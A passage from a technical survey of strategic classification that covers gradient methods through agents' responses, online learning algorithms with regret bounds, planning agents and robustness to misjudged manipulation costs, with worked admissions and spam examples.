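Forward unrolling is impractical for a neural network with thousands of parameters. Reverse unrolling must store every position the agent passes through. Geary and colleagues ran 1,000 steps to compute a response, so reverse unrolling would store 1,000 positions per agent, or about 32 with checkpoints. In a robotics task, *Theseus* (2022) found that memory use grew in proportion to the number of steps under unrolling but stayed constant under implicit differentiation. Implicit differentiation also did better on the test data, although its training loss fluctuated more.

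Keeping only the last $K$ steps saves time and memory but biases the gradient. Shaban and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows if the inner problem is strongly convex. They also prove that even a one-step version can reach a stationary point in some settings, the simplest being when the outer loss depends on the outer parameters only through the inner solution. In strategic classification, the outer loss also depends on these parameters directly, because they define the rule that scores the agent. Shaban and colleagues show that truncation can prevent convergence to a stationary point when the loss has this direct dependence.

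Suppose an unqualified raw-score agent starts at $x=-1$ and the learner chooses the weight $b$ to minimise the agent's final score, $bz = -b+b^2$. The direct derivative is $b-1$ and the indirect derivative, through the agent's response, is $b$. They sum to zero at the best weight, 0.5. Keeping only the last 10 steps of the search captures 65 per cent of the indirect derivative, so training settles at a weight of 0.61. Ignoring the indirect derivative gives a weight of 1. *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) proposes an estimate that uses derivatives along a few random directions, which needs little memory and avoids this bias.

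Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026) show in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* that the error in the derivative can grow before it shrinks, even while the search gets steadily closer to its solution. If each step multiplies the distance to the solution by at most $\rho$, their bound on the error after $k$ steps contains a term proportional to $k\rho^{k-1}$. For $\rho=0.9$, this term rises until about the tenth step. The early positions are far from the solution, and the derivatives there introduce errors that later steps take time to reduce. Leaving the early steps out of the derivative calculation therefore reduces both the error and the memory needed. Starting each search from the agent's response to the previous rule has a similar effect. The problem doesn't arise in the example above, where the derivative of each step is the same everywhere, but it can with a neural network.

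Implicit differentiation avoids all this if the learner has the exact response. Shaban and colleagues warn that if the response is only approximate, the resulting gradient may not even give a descent direction. This warning applies to the method of Geary and colleagues, who "aggressively cap" the number of search steps to limit the computation needed for training.

### Total-gradient training on nine datasets

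Geary and colleagues tested whether the indirect derivative is worth computing. They trained neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units in four ways. Ordinary training ignored manipulation. Direct-gradient training recomputed the agents' responses as the rule changed but treated them as fixed when differentiating. One version used the gradient response and the other used the Lagrangian response. Total-gradient training used the Lagrangian response and included the indirect derivative. The table gives strategic accuracy on test data, in per cent.

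| Dataset | Ordinary | Direct, gradient response | Direct, Lagrangian response | Total gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Customer Churn | 80.75 | 67.55 | 81.30 | 85.50 |
| Default of credit card clients | 81.55 | 81.32 | 82.23 | 82.53 |
| Employee | 74.87 | 76.58 | 76.80 | 76.91 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.20 | 56.42 | 60.81 | 64.19 |
| Houses | 93.31 | 93.19 | 95.13 | 96.00 |
| HR Analytics | 78.84 | 80.25 | 78.71 | 78.21 |
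| Mobile c36 | 62.18 | 63.60 | 85.96 | 64.46 |
| Statlog | 71.00 | 68.00 | 69.50 | 71.00 |
| Water Quality | 60.11 | 57.56 | 58.29 | 62.30 |

Total-gradient training had the highest accuracy on six datasets, tied with ordinary training on Statlog, and was beaten on HR Analytics and Mobile c36. Geary and colleagues conclude that it "consistently" gives higher accuracy, but most of the leads are small. The paper labels its error margins as 95 per cent intervals, yet they match one standard error. On Statlog, for example, an accuracy of 71 per cent on 200 test points has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, which is the printed margin. If we treat the test results as independent, only the leads over the runner-up on Bank Customer Churn and Give Me Some Credit exceed two standard errors of the difference. The margins also leave out any variation between training runs.

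Comparing the last two columns comes closest to isolating the effect of the indirect derivative. Including it helped on seven datasets and hurt on two, with a drop of 21.5 points on Mobile c36. Direct-gradient training with the Lagrangian response averaged slightly higher across all nine datasets, at 76.5 per cent against 75.7.

The quality of the simulated response also matters. Geary and colleagues' 2025 experiments on Give Me Some Credit used only direct-gradient training. A neural network trained with the gradient response had 50.1 per cent accuracy against the Lagrangian response, about the same as one trained without any response. Training with the Lagrangian response raised this to 54.3 per cent, but accuracy on unaltered data fell from 73.6 to 62.5 per cent.

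The test favours the methods that train with the Lagrangian response, because the test responses combine it with the gradient response. A network could therefore score well when these two searches fail to cross its boundary, even if a real applicant could.

### Agents on the boundary give no gradient

A more basic difficulty may bear on the mixed results. The derivation below is new, but Levanon and Rosenfeld already showed in 2022 that the ordinary hinge loss on presented features is flat for every agent who moves.

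A yes-or-no agent who moves lands exactly on the boundary. If the rule changes slightly, they land on the new boundary, so their score is zero both before and after:

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta} + \nabla_z h \cdot \frac{dz}{d\theta} = 0$$

The loss depends on the presented features only through the score, so its total derivative is zero too. For example, raising $b$ by 0.1 raises the score of the agent at $(3,2)$ by 0.1 at their current position, but they then stop 0.1 earlier, which lowers it by the same amount. The result doesn't depend on the label or on whether the rule is linear. It also holds for the per-feature costs of Shrivastava and colleagues, where agents also land on the boundary.

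The loss jumps when an agent gives up, and it changes only then. A learner that averages derivatives over its sample misses this jump, however large the sample, because almost surely no agent in it is exactly at the point of giving up.

In the admissions example, suppose the college scores people by $z-t$, uses the logistic loss and adjusts only the threshold $t$. Everyone who moves has a loss of $\log 2 = 0.693$, whether or not they are qualified, so only the people who don't move contribute to the derivative. At a threshold of 5, lowering the threshold would reduce the loss for qualified people above it by more than it would increase the loss for unqualified people below 3. The net derivative is +0.057, so gradient descent lowers the threshold, although the college should raise it to 7.

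The missing term comes from the people who start near 3. If the threshold rises by a small amount $\delta$, a share $\delta/10$ of the population gives up, and each person's loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127. This contributes -0.057 to the derivative, which cancels the other terms at a threshold of 5 and outweighs them between 5 and 7. The table shows where gradient descent settles when it starts between 5 and 7.

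| Terms in the gradient | Final threshold | Strategic risk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 5.44 | 15.6 |
| Direct and indirect | 4.43 | 25.7 |
| Direct, indirect and jumps | 7.00 | 0.0 |

Adding the indirect derivative without the jumps makes the rule worse here. With the direct derivative alone, unqualified people on the boundary push the threshold up, as they do in retraining. The indirect derivative cancels that push, and without the jumps nothing replaces it. This might be what went wrong on Mobile c36, but nobody has tested it. The simulated agents in Geary and colleagues' training also may not land exactly on the boundary, because their searches are capped.

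Even the complete gradient is weak. Between thresholds of 5 and 7, the college's error rate falls from 20 per cent to zero, but its average logistic loss falls only from 0.233 to 0.229. The loss changes so little because it is the same for qualified and unqualified people on the boundary.

### Getting the signal back

Statisticians know the missing-jump problem from other settings. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) rules out differentiating inside an average when the function jumps. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) gives a simple example, where the function to maximise is the average, over a standard normal $s$, of $-\tfrac12\theta^2$ plus 1 whenever $s+\theta \ge 0$. Differentiating inside the average gives $-\theta$, which is zero at $\theta=0$. The true derivative there is 0.40, because a higher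 $\theta$ makes the extra 1 more likely. The best $\theta$ is about 0.37.

One remedy is to add the missing term. *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (2018) constructs an unbiased gradient estimate for functions that jump only at the boundaries between regions. In strategic classification, the learner would need to know how many people are on the verge of giving up and what their labels are, and it would have to estimate both from people near that point.

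Smoothing the agent's payoff is another remedy, since a smoothed agent's score doesn't stay fixed. In the earlier example with a starting score of -1, raising $b$ by 0.01 raises the presented score by 0.012 at temperature $\tau=1$. At $\tau=0.2$, the same change raises the score of an agent at the highest point of the smoothed payoff by only 0.001. As the temperature falls, agents who have crossed contribute less to the gradient, and the response becomes concentrated in the few who are about to cross. With half the squared distance as the cost, the jump disappears only if $\tau$ is more than about 0.68 times the length of $w$, so it can return at the same temperature if the weights grow during training. A higher temperature therefore gives the learner a stronger gradient but makes the agents' behaviour less realistic.

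The strategic hinge loss avoids the trade-off for linear rules. Levanon and Rosenfeld show that it can be written as the ordinary hinge loss on presented features with a correction for the part of the agent's budget that they didn't spend. Under plain distance, the score inside the strategic hinge is

$$w\cdot x + b + 2\|w\| \;=\; h(z) + \big(2 - c(x,z)\big)\,\|w\|$$

for an agent who moves or is already accepted. When an agent moves, $h(z)$ is stuck at zero, but the cost still changes with the rule, so the learner gets a gradient. If the college applies the logistic loss to this corrected score, which is $x-t+2$, gradient descent settles at a threshold of 7.

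A non-linear rule has no such formula, but the Lagrangian response gives the cost of each move and the derivative of that cost. If a change in the rule raises the score at the point the agent moves to by a small amount $\delta$, their cost falls by about $\mu_1\delta$. For the agent at $(3,2)$, raising $b$ by 0.1 lowers the cost from 1.28 to 1.125, close to the predicted fall of 0.16. A loss based on unspent budget could therefore give a neural network a gradient from the people who move. Geary and colleagues trained their network with cross-entropy on the presented features. This is the logistic loss, which has the flat stretch.

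## How can a learner optimise without seeing agents' costs or true features?

The methods in the last section simulate each agent's response, so they need the agent's true features and manipulation cost. A bank usually has neither, because its records show only what applicants chose to present. But it can publish a rule, see what people do, and then change the rule. Each round $t$ of this repeated game has three steps:

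- The learner publishes a rule $f_t$.
- An agent arrives, sees the rule and presents features. The learner doesn't see the agent's true features $x_t$ or cost.
- The learner accepts or rejects the agent, finds out the true label $y_t$, and updates the rule.

Agents may all have different costs, and they need not come from a fixed population. Dong and colleagues even let an adversary choose the sequence of agents in advance.

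The last step is a strong assumption in some applications. Users can report that a spam filter blocked a legitimate message, but a bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The online algorithms below all assume that the learner sees the label whatever the classifier decides.

### Two kinds of regret

Let $z_t(f)$ be the features that agent $t$ would present under rule $f$. After $T$ rounds, the learner's Stackelberg regret is

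$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(f_t,\, z_t(f_t),\, y_t\big) \;-\; \min_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(f,\, z_t(f),\, y_t\big)$$

Ordinary (external) regret uses $z_t(f_t)$ in both sums. It compares the learner with the best fixed rule on the features that agents presented, as if they would have presented the same features under any rule. Either kind of regret is low if it grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per round tends to zero.

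Suppose the college in the admissions example publishes a threshold of 5.5 in two rounds. An unqualified applicant with a true score of 4 arrives in round one, and a qualified applicant with a true score of 5 arrives in round two. Both present 5.5 and get in, so the college makes one error. Since the two presented scores are identical, every threshold makes at least one error on these records, and the ordinary regret is 0. But with a threshold of 6.5, the first applicant would have had to raise their score by 2.5 points and would have kept it at 4 instead, while the second would have raised theirs by 1.5 points and got in. The college would have made no errors, so the Stackelberg regret is 1.

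Chen, Liu and Podimata (2020), in *Grinding the Space*, prove that the two goals can be incompatible. In their example, the learner has only two linear rules, A and B, and agents can move by up to 0.1. The table shows each rule's error rate (%) on the features that agents present under A and under B.

| | Features presented under A | Features presented under B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by rule A | 20 | 90 |
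| Errors by rule B | 5 | 25 |

Rule A is better, with 20 per cent errors against 25 for rule B. But whichever rule the learner publishes, A looks much worse than B on the learner's records. When the learner publishes B, this happens because three quarters of the population are qualified people who would take a small step to satisfy A but have no reason to take it under B.

If the learner publishes A in a share $q$ of rounds, its average regret per round is $0.15q$ for ordinary regret and $0.05(1-q)$ for Stackelberg regret. They can't both tend to zero, because low ordinary regret requires settling on B, the stable rule, and low Stackelberg regret requires settling on A. The no-regret learners that Farina and Perdomo use to reach a stable mixture have low ordinary regret, so here they would end up with B, the worse rule.

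### Estimating a gradient from the loss alone

Dong and colleagues assume that agents value the raw score and that their costs meet conditions that make the learner's loss on each agent a convex function of the rule's weights $w$. Gradient descent would then work, but the learner can't compute the gradient for an agent who responds to the rule, because it sees only the features the agent presented and not how they would have changed under slightly different weights.

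It does see the loss, though, and that is enough for an estimate. The learner draws a random direction $S$ of length 1, publishes $w + \delta S$ instead of $w$, and observes the loss $\ell_t(w + \delta S)$. With $p$ features, the estimate is

$$G = \frac{p}{\delta}\;\ell_t(w + \delta S)\; S$$

On average, $G$ equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the agent's loss averaged over all weights within $\delta$ of $w$. (Dong and colleagues define the smoothed loss as an average over the surface of this ball, but the result requires the whole ball.)

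The earlier unqualified agent with $x = 0.5$ has loss $0.5b + b^2$ when the weight is $b$, so the derivative at $b = 1$ is 2.5. With $\delta = 0.1$, the learner publishes either 1.1 or 0.9. The losses are 1.76 and 1.26, which give estimates of 17.6 and -12.6. These average to 2.5, the same as the derivative, so on average the estimate includes the indirect part even though the learner knows neither $x$ nor the cost.

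However, a single estimate is very noisy. A larger $\delta$ would reduce the noise but move the published rule further from the one the learner thinks is best.

Qualified agents don't respond in this model, so the learner can compute an exact gradient once the label shows that an agent was qualified. The algorithm uses exact gradients in these rounds and estimates in the others. After each step, if the weights are outside a slightly shrunken version of the permitted set, it moves them back into it so that the next perturbed rule is also permitted.

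If a share $\sigma$ of agents are strategic, the expected Stackelberg regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T} \;+\; \sqrt{p}\;\sigma^{1/4}\; T^{3/4}$$

When $\sigma$ is a fixed share, the bound grows like $\sqrt{p}\,T^{3/4}$, and when nobody is strategic it grows like $\sqrt{T}$. The bound improves slowly as $\sigma$ falls. Reducing the strategic share from everyone to 1 in 10,000 shrinks the second term only by a factor of 10. The learner needs only an upper bound on $\sigma$.

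### Dividing up the space of rules

If agents have a yes-or-no payoff and the learner counts errors, the loss is not convex and can jump when the rule changes slightly. Chen and colleagues handle this case for linear rules with the Grinder algorithm. The learner doesn't know the agents' costs but knows the furthest distance $r$ that any agent will move.

Suppose an unqualified applicant presents a score of 3 and nobody can move by more than 2. The applicant's true score is at most 5, so they would never have presented more than 7. The college can conclude that any threshold above 7 would have correctly rejected them, without having tried one. In general, if agents move by at most $r$, an agent's true features lie within $r$ of the presented ones, and their response to any other rule lies within $2r$ of the presented ones. The learner therefore knows the loss of every rule whose boundary is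 more than $2r$ from the presented features.

Grinder keeps the space of rules divided into pieces, and in each round it does the following:

- Pick a piece at random, favouring those with a low estimated loss, and publish a random rule from it.
- Use the presented features to cut the pieces, so that each new piece contains either only rules whose loss is now known or only rules whose loss may still be unknown.
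- For each piece with a known loss, divide that loss by the probability of having been able to infer it, and add the result to the piece's total. Without this division, pieces that the learner rarely gets information about would look better than they are.

Let $V$ be the volume of the whole space of rules divided by the volume of the smallest piece. The Stackelberg regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T \log V \log(TV)}$, and Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than order $\sqrt{T \log V}$. If $V$ stays moderate, the upper bound is much better than $T^{3/4}$. But $V$ depends on the agents who arrive. If the volume of the smallest piece halved every round, $\log V$ would grow in proportion to $T$, and the upper bound would be larger than the number of rounds.

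The probability in the last step is also a problem, because it depends on how the agent would have responded to rules the learner didn't publish. The theorem assumes an oracle that supplies this probability. In simulations, Chen and colleagues replaced the oracle with regression estimates, and Grinder still did better than the algorithms they compared it with.

### Voting among a list of rules

Suppose the learner has a list of $N$ candidate rules, one of which makes no errors once agents have responded. Without manipulation, the standard method is Halving, which predicts by majority vote of the remaining rules and then crosses off every rule that was wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes.

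*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) shows that Halving can fail completely when agents respond. We can illustrate their example with ten certificates and ten candidate rules, each of which accepts the holders of a different one. An applicant with no certificate can obtain any one of them. An applicant who has one can give it up, but swapping it for another costs too much.

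Each certificate gets only one vote out of ten, so the majority rejects everybody. A qualified applicant with no certificate then has no reason to get one, and the learner wrongly rejects them. But any of the ten rules would have accepted this applicant, because the applicant would have obtained whichever certificate the rule required. The learner therefore can't eliminate any rule, and it can make the same mistake forever.

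Taking a vote among the rules on final outcomes doesn't help. All ten would accept an applicant with no certificate, so the learner does too. Unqualified applicants who hold the wrong certificates then give them up and are accepted. The learner can't see which certificate they gave up, so it can't tell which rule was wrong.

Ahmadi and colleagues solve this by requiring a much smaller vote for acceptance. If each agent can reach at most $k$ other positions, the learner accepts a position when at least $1/(k+2)$ of the remaining rules accept it.

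- If it wrongly accepts someone, it crosses off every rule that accepts the position they presented. That is at least a share $1/(k+2)$ of the rules.
- If it wrongly rejects someone, they didn't move, and neither their own position nor any of the $k$ others had enough votes. These $k+1$ positions together have the votes of less than a share $(k+1)/(k+2)$ of the rules. More than a share $1/(k+2)$ therefore accept none of them, and the learner crosses those rules off.

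The learner never eliminates the perfect rule, so it makes at most $(k+2)\ln N$ mistakes. In the example with ten certificates, each certificate starts with a tenth of the vote, which is above the threshold of a twelfth, so the learner accepts all ten. Each time it accepts an unqualified holder, it eliminates one rule, so it makes at most nine mistakes. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer in this example.

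The guarantee is much weaker if no rule on the list is perfect. If the best rule makes $E$ errors, a weighted version of the vote makes at most $e(k+2)(\ln N + E)$ errors, where $e$ is about 2.72. For $k = 10$ and a best rule that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, this allows a long-run error rate of about 33 per cent. Any deterministic learner makes at least $kE$ errors in some cases, so a factor of at least $k$ is unavoidable for such learners.

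Ahmadi and colleagues remove the factor with an algorithm that accepts everyone in a few randomly chosen rounds. The learner sees true features in those rounds, so it can work out how every rule on the list would have done. If the sequence of agents is fixed in advance, the regret is at most of order $T^{2/3}(\ln N)^{1/3}$.

All these methods require the learner to know which moves are possible. For the weighted vote, a list that includes some impossible moves also works, although $k$ must then count those too. The voting methods also rely on rejected agents presenting their true features, an assumption that Shao and colleagues drop.

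### Correcting the presented features

The perceptron is an algorithm for learning a linear rule one example at a time. With one feature, it accepts $z$ when $wz + b \ge 0$, and after each mistake it adds $yz$ to $w$ and $y$ to $b$. If some linear rule separates the two classes with a positive margin, the perceptron makes only a finite number of mistakes on fixed data.

It can fail when agents respond. Suppose an unqualified applicant at 0 and a qualified applicant at 1 take turns, and each unit of movement costs 1. A threshold of 2.5 would be right about both. But suppose the perceptron reaches $w = 1$ and $b = -1$, which is a threshold of 1. The unqualified applicant moves to 1 and gets in. The update changes the rule to $w = 0$ and $b = -2$, which rejects everyone. The qualified applicant then presents 1 and is turned away, and the update restores $w = 1$ and $b = -1$. The perceptron makes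 a mistake in every round from then on. (Starting from $w = b = 0$, with the unqualified applicant first, it gets into this loop by round five.)

The two applicants present identical features, so the learner has to correct the features it sees. Shen and colleagues study this correction when everyone has the same known cost, proportional to distance, so that agents move up to a known distance $r$. The learner publishes its fitted boundary shifted by $r$ towards the accepted side, as in the earlier section on shifted boundaries. If an agent presents features exactly on the published boundary and turns out to be unqualified, the learner records them as having started a distance $r$ further back. It records everyone else's features as presented.

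These corrected records, which Shen and colleagues call proxy data, may differ from the true features. An unqualified agent on the boundary may have moved by less than $r$, and a qualified one may have moved too. In both cases, the proxy data place the agent further onto the correct side than its true features do. A linear rule that separates the true features therefore also separates the proxy data, as long as the published rule's direction is never more than 90 degrees from the separating rule's direction. With this correction, the perceptron in the example makes three mistakes and then none.

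Shen and colleagues also propose a learner that refits a maximum-margin rule to all the proxy data after each round. They prove that it always satisfies the condition on directions. Let $m$ be the largest margin by which a linear rule separates the true features, and let $D$ be half the width of the data plus $r$. For ordinary distance, their results imply at most

$$8\left(\frac{D}{m}\right)^2 \ln\frac{D}{m}$$

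mistakes, besides up to two at the start. With $D/m = 10$ this is about 1,840. The perceptron's worst-case bound can be better by a logarithmic factor, but the maximum-margin learner generally made fewer mistakes in tests on lending data and synthetic data.

It can also make manipulation unnecessary, because if $m$ is greater than $r$, every qualified person is already past the shifted boundary of the maximum-margin rule. Shen and colleagues prove that their learner then sees only a finite number of manipulations, and that it converges to this rule if agents are drawn independently from a fixed population. The corrected perceptron lacks this guarantee. It changes its rule only after a mistake, so it can settle on a rule that makes no errors but still forces some qualified people to manipulate.

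### Agents who plan ahead

So far, each agent has cared only about the current round. An agent who will return in later rounds may do better by misleading the learner. For example, a spammer could send messages that are sure to be blocked, filled with words that the filter will then learn to associate with spam. The spammer could benefit later, when the filter relies on the wrong words.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, remove most of this incentive by making the learner slower. Suppose that an agent values a payoff in the next round at $\gamma$ times the same payoff now, where $\gamma$ is below 1, and that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the learner waits $D$ rounds before using what an agent presented, then misleading it can affect only payoffs at least $D$ rounds away. Together these are worth at most

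$$\gamma^D + \gamma^{D+1} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

A rational agent won't give up more than this now, so they present something within that amount of their best response. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delay of 47 rounds is enough to keep the sacrifice below 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, Haghtalab and colleagues' formula gives a delay of 691 rounds.

The learner then faces short-sighted agents who respond slightly wrongly, and the effect depends on their payoff. A raw-score agent whose cost is half the squared distance they move loses $\tfrac12 d^2$ by ending up a distance $d$ from their best response. If they accept a loss of at most $\epsilon$, they stay within $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ of it, and their score changes only a little. A yes-or-no agent who gains almost nothing by moving could stay put and lose almost nothing, but this would change the learner's decision. The learner's loss is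 therefore unreliable for agents who find moving barely worthwhile.

A simple way to create the delay is to run $D$ copies of an algorithm in turn, each learning only from its own rounds. For an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{p}\,T^{3/4}$, each copy gets $T/D$ rounds, so the total is

$$D \cdot \sqrt{p}\left(\frac{T}{D}\right)^{3/4} = \sqrt{p}\; D^{1/4}\; T^{3/4}$$

This matches, up to logarithmic factors, the bound that Haghtalab and colleagues state for strategic classification, which has $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $D$. Learning is therefore slower when agents plan ahead, but still possible as long as they discount the future and the learner knows by how much.

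### Estimating how the population shifts

Instead of learning from one agent at a time, a learner can publish a rule to many people, see how the whole distribution of records changes, and estimate the missing indirect derivative from that. This is the approach of Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*. Suppose that records $s$ have a density $q(s; \mu)$ of a known form, and that only its parameter $\mu$, such as the mean, depends on the rule $\theta$. The derivative of the strategic risk is then

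$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell(s;\theta)\big] \;+\; \left(\frac{d\mu}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(s;\theta)\,\nabla_\mu \log q(s;\mu)\big]$$

The learner can estimate both expectations from its current records. It estimates $d\mu/d\theta$ by comparing $\mu$ under the rules it has already published.

This method would have solved the earlier example, in which retraining converged to the worst rule. The loss there was $\tfrac12\varphi^2 - s\varphi$, and people responded with $s = 0.8\,\theta$. A learner that publishes 0.5 and then 0.6 sees responses of 0.40 and 0.48, so it estimates that $s$ rises by 0.8 per unit of $\theta$. At 0.5, the direct derivative is 0.1, so a learner using it alone would lower the rule. The indirect derivative is $-0.5 \times 0.8 = -0.4$, which makes the total -0.3, so the learner should raise the rule instead, and it continues until it reaches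 the optimum at 1.

*Outside the Echo Chamber*, the 2021 paper that proved how bad a stable rule can be, separates estimating the agents' response from optimising the rule. It assumes that everyone's features shift by $M\theta$, where $M$ is an unknown matrix. This happens when agents value the raw score and share a quadratic cost. The learner first publishes a variety of rules and estimates $M$ by regression. It then subtracts the estimated shift from its records to recover the original features, and finds the best rule by simulation, without publishing more rules.

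Both methods depend on having the right model of the shift, and a simple model can fail with yes-or-no agents. In the admissions example, a fifth of applicants move up by 1 on average at any threshold from 2 to 10, so the mean presented score is always 5.2. A learner that tracked only the mean would conclude that its threshold had no effect on anyone. It would then estimate the indirect derivative as zero, which would reduce its method to retraining.

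### What each method needs

The table compares what the learner must know in advance and how long learning takes. For methods with a regret bound, it gives the approximate number of rounds needed to reduce the average Stackelberg regret to $\epsilon$, ignoring constants and factors of $\log T$.

| Method | What the learner must know | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimates (Dong and colleagues) | That each agent's loss is convex in the rule, and that qualified agents don't move | $p^2/\epsilon^4$ rounds |
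| The same with delayed updates (Haghtalab and colleagues) | Also the discount factor $\gamma$ | $p^2/\big((1-\gamma)\,\epsilon^4\big)$ rounds |
| Grinder (Chen and colleagues) | The furthest distance anyone moves, and the oracle's probabilities | $(\log V)^2/\epsilon^2$ rounds |
| Biased vote (Ahmadi and colleagues) | The possible moves, and a list of rules that includes a perfect one | At most $(k+2)\ln N$ mistakes |
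| Maximum margin on proxy data (Shen and colleagues) | The cost, which is the same for everyone, and that a linear rule separates the true features | A finite number of mistakes |
| Estimating a linear shift | The form of the shift | At least one more published rule than the rule has parameters, with many people under each |

Knowing less about the agents can make learning very slow. With 10 features and a target of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the gradient estimates need about a million rounds, and the learner publishes a new rule in each one. Agents can respond as the theory assumes only if they know the exact rule in force when they arrive. This may be feasible for an automated system that senders can probe, but a college that admits students once a year would do better to estimate the shift from a few published rules, or to find out what manipulation costs agents.

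## What happens when agents do not respond as the model assumes?

A college wants to accept applicants whose original scores are at least 5. It expects applicants to raise their scores by 2 points, so it publishes a threshold of 7. If applicants can raise their scores by only 1 point, the college wrongly rejects the qualified people with original scores between 5 and 6, who make up 10 per cent of applicants. If applicants can raise their scores by 3 points, the college wrongly accepts the unqualified people with original scores between 4 and 5, and the error rate is again 10 per cent.

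An applicant will change their score by up to 2 divided by the cost per point, so a given error in the college's estimate of that cost misclassifies more applicants when the cost is low. If a point costs 2 and the college believes it costs 1.9, it misclassifies about 0.5 per cent of applicants. If a point costs 0.5 and the college believes it costs 0.4, it misclassifies 10 per cent.

### How a small mistake about costs can ruin a rule

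The damage can be far worse if many people start close to the line between qualified and unqualified. Suppose every unqualified applicant starts at 4.995 and every qualified one at 5. A college that expects people to move up to 2 points needs a threshold between 6.995 and 7 to separate them. If people can actually move 2.01 points, only half a per cent further, the unqualified can reach 7.005 and all of them get in. If the college makes the opposite mistake and expects 2.01 points when people can move only 2, it sets a threshold above 7.005 and rejects every qualified applicant.

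Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove a similar result for any two costs that weight the features differently. There is some population for which each cost has a perfect linear rule, but any perfect rule for the first cost has an error rate of $\epsilon$ under the second, and any perfect rule for the second has an error rate of $1-\epsilon$ under the first. In the example above, $\epsilon$ is the share of unqualified applicants. If that share is a half, a college that assumes the wrong cost does no better than a coin toss, whichever of the two costs it assumes.

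They also consider a more natural population, with two equally large groups whose features follow normal distributions with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. Let $m$ be the distance from each group's centre to the midpoint between them, and let $e$ be the distance by which the wrong cost displaces the boundary. The error rate is then

$$\tfrac12\left[\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m-e}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m+e}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

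where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $m = 3\sigma$ and the learner knows the cost, the error rate is 0.13 per cent, however far people can move. But suppose people can move $30\sigma$ and the learner expects $33\sigma$. The boundary is then off by $3\sigma$, so the rule rejects half of the qualified group, and the error rate is 25 per cent.

Even so, a poor estimate of costs can be much better than none. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) simulates people who value the raw score, some of whom find manipulation ten times easier than others. The learner predicts a number from three behaviours, the most informative of which is also the easiest to manipulate. The table shows the squared error after people respond. The "wrong costs" are twice the true ones and ignore how changing one behaviour affects the cost of changing another.

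| Rule | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 3,961 |
| The same, refitted once | 626 |
| The same, refitted 1,000 times | 1.96 |
| Anticipating manipulation, correct costs | 1.94 |
| Anticipating manipulation, wrong costs | 10.8 |
| The same, refitted twice | 2.5 |

Each refit uses the data from all earlier rounds. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight chose this example to show how badly standard methods can fail, so the gap will usually be smaller. But it suggests that the learner could use rough cost estimates to avoid the disastrous early rounds, then correct the rule by retraining.

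### The review-spam experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm with the wrong cost function on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. They used 15 of the 60 features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and roughly guessed how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each one. They set the cost of removing links or phone numbers at 1 per standard deviation, because spam loses much of its purpose without them, and the cost of adding words at only 0.1.

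The simulated spammers responded according to one cost, and the algorithm assumed another:

$$c_{\text{true}}(x,z) = (1-\epsilon)\max\{0,\, \alpha\cdot(z-x)\} + \epsilon\,\|z-x\|^2, \qquad c_{\text{assumed}}(x,z) = \max\{0,\, \alpha'\cdot(z-x)\}$$

The assumed cost leaves out the squared-distance term, and its weights $\alpha'$ are a noisy copy of the true weights $\alpha$. In one test the noise rotated the weight vector by about 23 degrees, and another test varied the angle. Hardt and colleagues also varied how much the spammers gamed the classifier. They report the results only as graphs, in which their algorithm beat a linear support vector machine even with little gaming and a substantially wrong cost.

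However, they varied the amount of gaming by multiplying both costs by the same factor, so the algorithm always had a roughly correct estimate of how far spammers would go. The experiment therefore didn't test the kind of mistake a college makes when it publishes a threshold of 7 for people who can only move 1 point. In Levanon and Rosenfeld's later tests, the algorithm also did no better than chance once the squared-distance term had enough weight.

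Hardt and colleagues got better results over a range of settings from a hybrid that mixes the assumed cost weights with the weights of the support vector machine. At one extreme, the hybrid is the support vector machine with its boundary shifted to allow for manipulation. This makes sense if the cost weights are unreliable, because the data then determine the boundary's direction, and the learner uses the cost only to decide how far to shift it.

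### Choosing one rule for a range of costs

A learner that can change its rule often can correct a wrong cost by watching how people respond. But low average regret over many rounds doesn't help the people it judges under a bad early rule, and some institutions get only one attempt. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give financial regulation and educational testing as examples. They let the learner specify a set $\mathcal{C}$ of plausible costs and choose the linear rule whose worst result over that set is best:

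$$\min_{w,b}\; \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\; R_c(w,b)$$

Here $R_c$ is the strategic risk if agents have cost $c$.

Suppose the college knows only that applicants can move by between 1 and 3 points. A threshold of 7 gives the lowest worst-case error rate, 10 per cent. A threshold of 8, which prepares for the most determined applicants, could wrongly reject 20 per cent of applicants. The college could instead use the middle of the possible costs. The cost per point is between 0.67 and 2, and the middle value of 1.33 implies moves of up to 1.5 points and a threshold of 6.5. If applicants can move 3 points, this threshold wrongly accepts 15 per cent of them.

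For linear rules with several features, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld replace the error count with the strategic hinge loss. The cost enters this loss only through one number, $k$, which is the most that an agent can add to their score by a move worth making. With plain distance, $k = 2\|w\|$. The average loss is

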